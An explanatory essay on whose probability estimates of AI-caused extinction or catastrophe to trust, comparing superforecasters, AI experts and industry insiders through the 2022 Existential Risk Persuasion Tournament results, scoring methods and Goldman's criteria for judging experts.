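# Superforecasters, AI experts or industry insiders: whose estimates of AI catastrophe to use

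## The three kinds of source and why the choice matters

Researchers, forecasters and company heads have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) kills much or all of humanity, or takes control of the future away from humans. These estimates are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something, because there is no long record of past cases to calculate them from. They vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of driving humanity extinct by 2100, while the median participant classed as an AI expert gave 3%. Anyone who weighs an AI policy's drawbacks against the harm it might prevent needs such an estimate, and so has to decide whose to use.

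### Three groups and their claims

Superforecasters are generalists. Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania found them by running forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year, and picking out the people whose answers were unusually accurate. Harvard Kennedy School (2026), reporting a conference talk by Tetlock, puts their success down to habits of mind and not to insider knowledge: they think in probabilities, revise when evidence arrives and commit to a number. Their claim to attention is a scored record. (The word has a second sense in work on forecasting machines, where, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, "superforecaster level" means the combined answer of a panel of skilled forecasters. In the debate over AI risk it means a person.)

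AI experts claim knowledge of the subject, but the label covers two groups. AI researchers publish technical work on AI, whatever they think of its dangers. AI risk specialists study those dangers, or try to reduce them, for a living. Treating the two as one group can hide a large difference in their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the 1,321 who answered one question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 5%. In the same year, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven experts whose initial median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%. The team had chosen people who were worried about AI, recruiting them through a funder's staff and the Effective Altruism community, many of whose members work on AI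 risk. The 25% figure therefore doesn't represent specialists in general, but it shows how widely estimates can vary among people called experts.

Industry insiders lead or work for the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, or did so until recently. They can claim private information, because they handle models before release and see test results that may never be published. When Anthropic, one of these companies, withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026, outsiders could not examine the model as its staff could and had to draw conclusions from the decision. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some forecasters took the decision itself as evidence that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold.

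The groups overlap. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, is both an AI researcher and a former industry insider who resigned from Google to speak freely about AI.

### Catastrophe, extinction, existential catastrophe

Published figures differ partly because people were answering different questions. The 2022 tournament asked about two outcomes. It defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction and has no settled definition. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction plus "unrecoverable collapse", which required world output to stay under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. A future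 in which billions of people live comfortably but decide nothing important could count under Grace and colleagues' wording but not under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition.

The outcomes also overlap only partly. An engineered plague that killed 15% of humanity, followed by recovery, would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one, while a loss of control in which nobody died would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI catastrophe. If someone thinks AI has a 20% chance of taking permanent control, and a 25% chance of killing nearly everyone if it does, they can report 20% for existential catastrophe or 5% for extinction. A careless reader will mistake those two figures for a fourfold disagreement, though both express the same opinion.

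Insiders' figures suffer most from this, because they tend to come from interviews. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. His range combines the danger from the model itself with the danger from people, organisations and states, and it has no date. It is roughly 26 to 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, but that ratio means very little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the same objection to online lists of "p(doom)" (probability of doom), in which many entries have no time frame and the meaning of "doom" varies. Reported figures can differ even for one person, as with Hinton, whose estimate is 10% to 20% in that work and 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future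 of AI*.

Better definitions would not end the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked a group of worried experts and a sceptical group, made up mostly of superforecasters, the same question with the same definition. After eight weeks, their medians were 20% and 0.12% respectively. The two groups were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being. Because that question covered both more harms and a longer period, we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap.

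Superforecasters give lower estimates than experts for extinction, but they can give higher ones for smaller disasters. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of superforecasters, the public and a mixed group of experts that includes computer scientists, economists and company staff. In the May and June 2026 round, it asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert said 62%. Superforecasters' lower estimates for extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI will be harmless.

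### What the choice is worth

The standard way to set a risk against a price is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size. With 8 billion people and the tournament's two medians for extinction by 2100:

- superforecasters: 0.0038 × 8 billion ≈ 30 million expected deaths
- AI experts: 0.03 × 8 billion = 240 million expected deaths

An expected death toll is an average over possible futures, and in most of those futures the toll from AI extinction is zero. Even a policy that eliminated the risk could not save more lives than this on average, so the maximum value of a risk-reducing policy varies about eightfold depending only on which source is used.

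Real policies remove only part of the risk. Suppose a policy costs $100 billion and removes a hundredth of it. On the superforecasters' figure, the policy saves about 300,000 expected lives at about $330,000 each. On the experts' figure, it saves 2.4 million at about $42,000 each. A government willing to pay $100,000 per life would adopt the policy on the experts' estimate and reject it on the superforecasters'. Counting future generations would make both totals far larger but leave their ratio the same.

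Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, said in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that ratios matter in calculations of this kind. A gap of under three percentage points near zero can change the answer tenfold, while a difference between 50% and 60% hardly changes it. For someone with a threshold in mind, the levels matter instead. If the aim is to keep the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 under 5%, the superforecasters' 2% implies that the aim is already met, and the experts' 12% implies that it is far from met.

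Rodriguez recalled interviewing Matt Clancy about whether scientific research does more good than harm, and said that Clancy's results differed greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used. Karger's advice was to run such a calculation with each group's forecasts and treat the answer as uncertain if it changes. This is sound advice, but a minister must still decide whether to sign a bill when the answer is uncertain. Estimates also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. The LEAP experts' median estimate for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

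### How a layperson can judge between experts

How a non-expert can choose between experts is an old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and cannot rely on any opinion of his own about the subject. The novice can still use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each kind has a counterpart in the dispute over AI risk.

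Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot check their premises. He can still watch whether one side rebuts every point while the other leaves points standing. That is some sign of superior knowledge, although Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters discussed the risks of AI for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially moved the other. The novice therefore has no winner to follow, and the contest may not even have been fair, since the researchers suspect that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed.

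Agreement is where Goldman's treatment is most exact. Let H be a disputed claim, say that advanced AI will be hard to control, and let expert X assert it. The strength of that evidence is a ratio: how likely X is to assert H if H is true, divided by how likely X is to assert it if H is false. Suppose the ratio is 2. Someone who began at even odds should move to 2 to 1. Now expert Y agrees, and a second ratio multiplies the first:

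P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is equally reliable and reached the view independently, this ratio is also 2, and the odds rise to 4 to 1. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1, however many such followers there are. A person who goes along with X only 40% of the time also adds nothing, if it is the same 40% whether H is true or false.

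Selection effects distort results when people join a group, or answer a survey, partly because of the belief under study. If a hundred AI risk specialists were already alarmed by the same few books when they entered the field, their estimates may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. The same concern applies to superforecasters, who are also a small community; Karger mentioned recruiting them on the forum where they coordinate. Averaging the groups' estimates does not remove the dependence within each group.

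Third-party appraisal mostly means credentials. Goldman treats these as an indirect form of agreement, because established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered its methods and accept its basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning certifies knowledge of machine learning, but it is less clear that it certifies any knowledge of wars, regulators or the difficulty of killing people in remote places, which an estimate of extinction also depends on. "Superforecaster" is an unusual credential because people earn it by scoring well on the accuracy of their forecasts.

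Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies, a gap that could arise without anyone lying. In the AI case, insiders have the most obvious stake, since they are judging the product their income depends on. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field matters more, because a novice cannot detect it by comparing one expert with another, and gives the example of researchers who overstate their evidence to attract funds. A critic could accuse AI risk specialists of doing this, since their field grows when funders are alarmed.

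Track records may be the novice's best evidence. Goldman argues that novices can check an expert's predictions once the outcomes are known, even if they couldn't have judged them beforehand. Few people in 2000 could have said whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Short-range forecasts about AI can be checked in the same way, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Claims that insiders and outsiders made about earlier dangerous technologies can also be checked.

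### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can be scored only if they are stated as numbers. Experts often say "a distinct possibility", which Tetlock told the Harvard Kennedy School audience can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and those with a reputation to lose have little reason to be more exact. Tetlock named two marks of good forecasting, calibration and resolution. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the things given a 30% chance come true. Someone who says "30% chance of rain" every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which days will be wet. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

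The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. For example, a forecaster might give a treaty an 80% chance of passing this year and a government a 30% chance of falling. If the treaty passes and the government survives, the forecaster scores (0.2² + 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.065. Someone who said 50% for both scores 0.25. Someone who said 99% for both was almost exactly right about the treaty but still scores 0.49, because squaring gives heavy weight to confident errors.

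This scoring method works badly for extinction. If humanity survives AI to 2100, a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009 on that question and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score about 0.00001, which is better by less than a thousandth of a point. Forecasting 81% instead of 80% on the treaty question would have improved that score by more than four times as much. Karger described the same problem with rare events in general. If one person says 1%, another says one in a million, and the event doesn't happen, nobody learns who was right. If extinction does happen, fewer than 5,000 people will be alive, so the forecasts will probably never be scored.

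## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2021 Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what informed people thought about long-run threats to humanity, and couldn't find one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that many people relied instead on a table of personal estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to ask many superforecasters and experts the same precisely worded questions, and then have the two groups try to persuade each other.

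The tournament opened in June 2022 and stopped taking forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other researchers soon used its estimates. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treated them as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but warned that this did not make them correct.

### How it ran

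The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the Forecasting Research Institute. Rose Hadshar, who did the same for AI, and the Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* both reverse the two numbers. That must be a mistake, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, more than the 80 she says took part.

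About 30 of the experts counted as AI experts, 14 as experts on biological risk and around ten as nuclear experts. The organisers recruited through academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history. The AI group therefore does not correspond neatly to either AI researchers or AI risk specialists, and the experts' 3% estimate for extinction caused by AI comes from only 29 people.

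The researchers spent about six months writing definitions, and the one for a catastrophe caused by AI ran to about three pages. Clancy counts 59 questions. (Many asked about several dates, which probably explains why the Institute later counted 172.) Everyone had to forecast the main risks, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The work then went through four stages:

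1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined a team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all fields, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, whose members argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made its last changes.

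Participants gave reasons for their forecasts, writing more than five million words. Each team also compiled a shared page with the strongest argument for its median forecast and plausible arguments for a higher or lower one. The organisers asked two questions, about engineered and natural pathogens, only in surveys before and after the tournament, because they feared that a written discussion of how pathogens could kill a tenth of humanity might help someone do it.

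### Reciprocal scoring

The organisers wanted to reward good arguments as well as good forecasts, so teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. Rewarding accuracy is simple for questions that resolve soon, and the Forecasting Research Institute has already scored the first batch. For questions about 2100, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed also testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements.

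The tournament used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and then predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. Suppose one person guesses that superforecasters will give AI extinction by 2100 a 0.5% chance and that experts will give it 4%, while another person guesses 5% and 20%. The final medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the first person scores better on both. Their own forecasts don't affect their scores, so someone who believes the risk is 30% can say so and still score well if they predict the two medians accurately.

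The method rewards accuracy only indirectly. In its original version, separate panels of accurate forecasters predict each other's answers. A forecaster who believes the other panel is trying to get the right answer should predict that it will give the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth, and so has a reason to work out that estimate carefully. A randomised experiment before the tournament found that this method and standard Brier scoring produced about equally accurate forecasts.

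That is encouraging, but such a comparison needs questions with known answers, and forecasts of extinction from AI can't be checked against outcomes. If nearly everyone in the group shares a mistake, the highest reciprocal score goes to whoever best predicts that mistake. Hadshar accepts that the evidence is too thin to establish whether good reciprocal scores go with accuracy over decades. This matters because the participants who were best at predicting others also tended to give lower estimates of risk.

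### The medians for AI

The table gives each group's final median, with the number of people who answered.

| Outcome | Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

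For later dates, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are closer as a ratio but further apart in percentage points. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The difference grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 1.07 for 2050 and 2.62 for 2100.

The gap for 2030 is larger than the gap for 2100, and expected deaths scale with the ratio, but the 2030 ratio may not be reliable. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million, and Karger warned that there is very little research on whether people can forecast such small probabilities accurately. A person who types 0.0001% may mean only "practically impossible", and 0.001% would have expressed that equally well while cutting the ratio from 200 to 20. This problem affects the eightfold gap for 2100 less.

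The two outcomes can also be combined:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe)

For 2100, the superforecasters' medians imply that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction about 18% of the time (0.38 ÷ 2.13), and the experts' medians imply 25% (3 ÷ 12). The experts' median for extinction is about 8 times as high as the superforecasters', mostly because their median for catastrophe is 5.6 times as high. Their implied chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction is only 1.4 times as high. These figures are rough, because dividing two medians doesn't give the median of individual answers. The pattern also doesn't hold for 2050, for which the same calculation gives 4% for superforecasters and 22% for experts.

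The groups also differed on when extinction might happen. Superforecasters placed more than 90% of their extinction risk after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds for the experts. The world may therefore have several decades to prepare if the superforecasters are right, but may not if the experts are.

### Nuclear war, pathogens and asteroids

If experts gave higher estimates for every risk, we could learn little about AI from their AI estimate. Their estimates for other causes of extinction partly test whether they did. This table shows median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. The experts in each row specialize in that risk, except in the last row.

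| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 | 0.4 |
| Pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 | 1.0 |
| Non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 | 0 |

The two groups nearly agreed on the last row, which covers asteroids, solar flares and anything else outside human control. Karger took this as evidence that experts don't exaggerate every small probability. He also noted that agreement was easier here because the record of impacts over millions of years gives forecasters a base rate to start from. No such record exists for AI, so the near-agreement doesn't show which group forecasts better without a base rate.

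The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* ranked topics by disagreement in percentage points, and AI came first. Measured by ratio, however, the disagreement over pathogens is ten times wider than the one over AI. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because only seven biological risk experts answered the closing survey it comes from, and they had not debated the question.

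Superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently depending on the size of the disaster. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. These estimates are consistent, because a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors in much of the world.

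### The spread inside each group

Participants' forecasts about AI varied widely, which the medians don't show. One participant later wrote that they had put the chance of AI extinction at 22%. Another recalled a teammate who believed humanity couldn't end unless God decided it should. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. The five who best predicted other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the superforecasters' median.

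Hadshar reports the tournament forecasts of the 78 superforecasters who filled in the closing survey. Their median for AI extinction was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Removing ten people from 88 can shift the median by at most five places in the ranking, so people five places apart near the middle must have differed by a factor of about 1.7, and the second digit of 0.38% is not meaningful. Removing eight of the 29 AI experts lowers their median from 3% to 2%.

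This spread is easy to miss because the published confidence intervals are fairly narrow. In the comments on the Institute's announcement, one reader calculated that the top of the superforecasters' 95% interval for extinction from all causes was only twice the bottom. Another pointed out that the interval is for the median superforecaster's estimate. It does not measure how uncertain each forecaster is or how much they disagree with one another.

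People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too, so a person's figure for AI partly reflects how fragile they think the world is in general. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median for AI extinction was 2%, between the two groups' medians, but the answer was extremely sensitive to how the question was asked.

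### What four months of debate changed

When participants first forecast alone, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was about 0.5% and the AI experts' was about 6%. By the end of the tournament, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio fell only from about 12 to about 8, and Karger called it roughly tenfold at both stages.

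The superforecasters and the experts both lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters ended slightly further from where the experts had started. If the two groups had been persuading each other, the superforecasters should have raised their estimates while the experts lowered theirs.

The gap in percentage points can narrow without any persuasion. Evidence multiplies odds, as in Goldman's example of the two experts. If both groups saw the same reassuring news and agreed that it halved the odds of extinction, the experts would drop from 6% to about 3.1% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap would shrink by about half, but the ratio would stay at about 12. Karger suggested news as an alternative explanation, since people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. The change is statistically significant (p below 0.05) if the forecasts are treated as independent,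 but members of the same teams had been reading one another's arguments for months, and Karger did not want to put much weight on the result.

Nobody can tell whether the groups converged on the shorter-range questions, because too few people recorded both an early and a late forecast. Karger described this as a flaw in the project.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

Some participants blamed the discussion itself. Karger, who followed it as it happened, saw experts cite Ord's book and superforecasters reply that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Neither side made progress after that. On other questions, participants would change their forecasts when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

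Participants were often harsher. One thought the debate was barely better than an ordinary internet argument and said that only about a third of the team joined in. Another had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically impossible. In a comment on the announcement, a participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for replies, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. Teammates mostly used anonymous usernames, exchanged written comments and never spoke, and several participants thought that calls or smaller teams would have worked better. Others remembered the tournament more favorably, including one who recalled good discussions in the later stages.

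These recollections come from a few people who chose to write online. They make it plausible that a better format would have changed more minds, but other evidence counts against poor discussion as the main reason so few did. The Institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants. In Rosenberg and colleagues' smaller debate, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone and, in Karger's judgement, largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet the two sides still stayed far apart.

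In the journal version of the results (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025), Karger and colleagues link the participants' suspected confirmation bias to the lack of feedback. Perfectly rational forecasters should have moved closer together after months of exchanging reasons, but ordinary people need a motive to look for their own mistakes. The risk of embarrassment provides that motive when they forecast next year's events, but it nearly disappears when they forecast events in 2100.

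Two findings fit this account. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where events could soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

The first of these findings can also be explained without bias, since a person who expects AI to improve exponentially will forecast modest changes at first and enormous ones later. The overestimate is harder to explain away, as it is a clear error about what other participants believed. But participants can misjudge their colleagues without misjudging AI. The lack of feedback also applies equally to the superforecasters, because someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.01% chance faces as little risk of embarrassment as someone who gives it 20%.

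### Where the next dollar should go

The two groups could not agree on the size of the risk, but they had similar priorities. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share on both questions in both surveys.

In a third question, participants said how they would divide $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on preventing catastrophes. The experts again put AI first. So did the superforecasters in the first survey, but after the tournament they put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought nuclear risk should receive more money in total, but saw AI as underfunded in 2022 and therefore the best use of an additional dollar.

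## The case for superforecasters

The argument starts from the poor record of expert forecasts. Over about twenty years, Tetlock asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they were poorly calibrated and that simple rules, such as assuming a recent trend would continue, were more accurate. They also did hardly better within their own specialities than outside them. Anyone who defers to AI experts therefore has to explain why specialist knowledge should improve forecasts about AI more than it improved the forecasts in Tetlock's study.

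But the study can't show that skilled generalists do better than experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by technicalities and Misha_Yagudin (both usernames) and the research consultancy Arb, points out that nobody had yet identified any skilled amateur forecasters when Tetlock collected his data. The evidence for generalists came later, from a competition.

### The Good Judgment Project

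IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a four-year contest between five teams to find better ways of forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers wanted questions of middling difficulty, about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013. They avoided questions that were hopeless to forecast, such as whether the stock market would rise the next day, and trivial ones, such as whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people the next day.

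Thousands of volunteers made forecasts for the project, which each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them to work together in teams. If they had reached the top by luck, most of them should have slid back towards the average the following year. Instead they became more accurate, according to a 2017 paper by Mellers and others, so skill must explain at least part of their lead. But their later scores also reflect help from the better teammates the project had given them.

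Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's average Brier scores, on more than 400 questions, were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. That range reflects all the project's methods, including how it combined forecasts. They also offer a rougher comparison of individual skill. To warn of half the events that happen, an ordinary forecaster would also raise false alarms for 31% of those that don't, compared with 16% for a superforecaster.

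### Did they beat intelligence analysts?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than analysts who could read secret intelligence. David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* published it in November 2013, relying on a participant in the project. Mellers and her co-authors repeated a version of it in their 2017 paper, citing a study that Seth Goldstein, the programme's manager at IARPA, wrote with others.

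Goldstein's study compared the analysts' internal prediction market with an algorithm that the Good Judgment Project used to combine its own forecasters' answers. In the market, the price of a bet on an event served as the group's probability. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. On 139 questions, it was 34.7% more accurate than the market. But it drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, and the researchers chose it after seeing how a range of methods had performed, although several others did almost as well.

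Much of the lead probably came from the algorithm. According to technicalities and colleagues, the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they traded in their own prediction market, and a plain average of their forecasts did notably worse.

Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have since confirmed that nobody has data comparing superforecasters with analysts directly. They admit that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. Their best evidence is indirect. The algorithm beat the analysts in the contest's third year, and a superforecaster-only market was about as accurate as the algorithm in the fourth. This makes a lead over the analysts plausible, but it is weak evidence about expertise, because the analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties. One commenter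 on the review pointed out that a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

Few studies have compared forecasters with real experts. In the best one that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, which is unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers are 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but consider it unproven that they beat experts. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment fairly objected that most of the studies they reviewed did not include superforecasters, but his objection adds no evidence that superforecasters beat experts.

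Superforecasters have scores on hundreds of questions, and hardly any AI expert has a comparable record. One contributor to the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argues that domain experts predict badly, that superforecasters predict much better, and that everyone should revise their view of AI risk accordingly. The 2022 tournament lends this argument some support, because superforecasters there could read the experts' reasoning for months and still gave low estimates.

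Tetlock and his co-authors expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction caused by AI lies far outside the range of probabilities on which they earned their reputation.

### Clancy's choice

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it may also bring forward the day when terrorists can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

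If pandemics kill people but never end civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh its dangers on both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts. The new dangers would cancel out the benefits only if they killed an extra 0.13% to 0.15% of the population every year, and both groups expect much less than that.

Extinction changes the answer. From the tournament's results, Clancy derived an annual chance of extinction, once the dangerous period begins, of 0.00016% for superforecasters and 0.02286% for experts. The second figure is 143 times the first. (The 84-fold gap given earlier for pathogens was between medians for 2100. Clancy's figures are annual, and they assume that neither transformative AI nor some other disaster comes first.)

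Speeding up science by a year means roughly one more year at that risk, with all of humanity's future at stake. On the experts' figure, faster science does harm if that future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. The threshold rises to about 20,000 to 100,000 years on the superforecasters' figure. Many people would say civilisation has a few good centuries left, but not many have a view about the next hundred thousand years.

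Clancy says he lacks the knowledge to judge the participants' arguments himself, which puts him in the position of Goldman's novice. He looks for indirect evidence instead, and gives about a 3-in-4 chance that the superforecasters are right and the experts wrong.

### People who predict others well

The tournament's reciprocal scoring measured how well participants predicted the two groups' medians. Those who predicted them well thought extinction much less likely than those who predicted them badly. The table shows estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100.

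| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

Clancy reasons that people who know what others will say probably understand the others' arguments, so their own estimates deserve more trust.

The people who best predicted others' estimates may only have conventional views. If everyone assumes that other people think as they do, anyone whose own estimate is near the medians will score well without understanding the arguments, and anyone who says 32% will score badly even if 32% is correct. This probably explains why the worst predictors gave such high estimates, but not why the best gave such low ones. People who succeeded by being conventional should cluster around the two medians, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Instead, the superforecasters who predicted best were below both medians,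 and the experts who predicted best were much closer to the superforecasters' median than to their own.

Superforecasters outscored experts at predicting other people's forecasts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Familiarity could account for some of the difference, since superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. An expert who knows that group well will also find its median forecast easy to predict, and may have picked up its opinions.

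Clancy's case would be stronger if people who were good at predicting events, and not only opinions, also gave low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked this using the tournament's short-range questions and found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk.

### Worry about unrelated risks

Clancy also suspects that some people are pessimistic in general. The tournament asked for the chance that, by 2100, asteroids, supervolcanoes or other non-human causes would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance at 0.14%, and the least worried third at 0.01%. Fear of AI should not affect estimates of the risk from asteroids, so Clancy infers that either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic.

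He thinks the experts are more likely to be wrong. People who overestimate the risk of catastrophe may well choose to study it, but he sees no reason why people who underestimate it would enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Optimists also learn of their mistakes in tournaments, while a specialist in catastrophes may work for years without such correction.

But superforecasters and experts gave the same median, 0.004%, for extinction from non-human causes. If experts are gloomier in general, why did they agree about asteroids? The two results concern different outcomes, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far likelier than one that kills everybody. They also sort the participants differently. Six imaginary forecasters show why that matters:

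| Forecaster | AI extinction | Natural catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expert B | 4% | 0.03% |
| Expert C | 20% | 0.14% |
| Superforecaster A | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Superforecaster B | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Superforecaster C | 5% | 0.14% |

The median estimate of the probability of natural catastrophe is 0.03% among both the experts and the superforecasters. Estimates differ more by how worried people are about AI. The two most worried, Expert C and Superforecaster C, both say 0.14%, which is seven times the 0.02% average of the two least worried, Superforecasters A and B.

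This weakens Clancy's inference, which depends on experts as a group being more pessimistic than superforecasters. The experts were no more pessimistic about extinction from natural causes. Still, the correlation means that if an individual expert or superforecaster gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity, temperament may account for part of that estimate.

Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the correlation reflects how fragile people think the world is, in which case it needn't be a bias. The death toll from a supervolcano that darkened the sky would depend on food stocks and on whether governments cooperated, and a person who expects governments to fail to cooperate will probably expect them to mishandle AI too. Clancy doesn't check either 0.14% or 0.01% against the geological record, so his argument doesn't show which third of the participants was closer to the truth.

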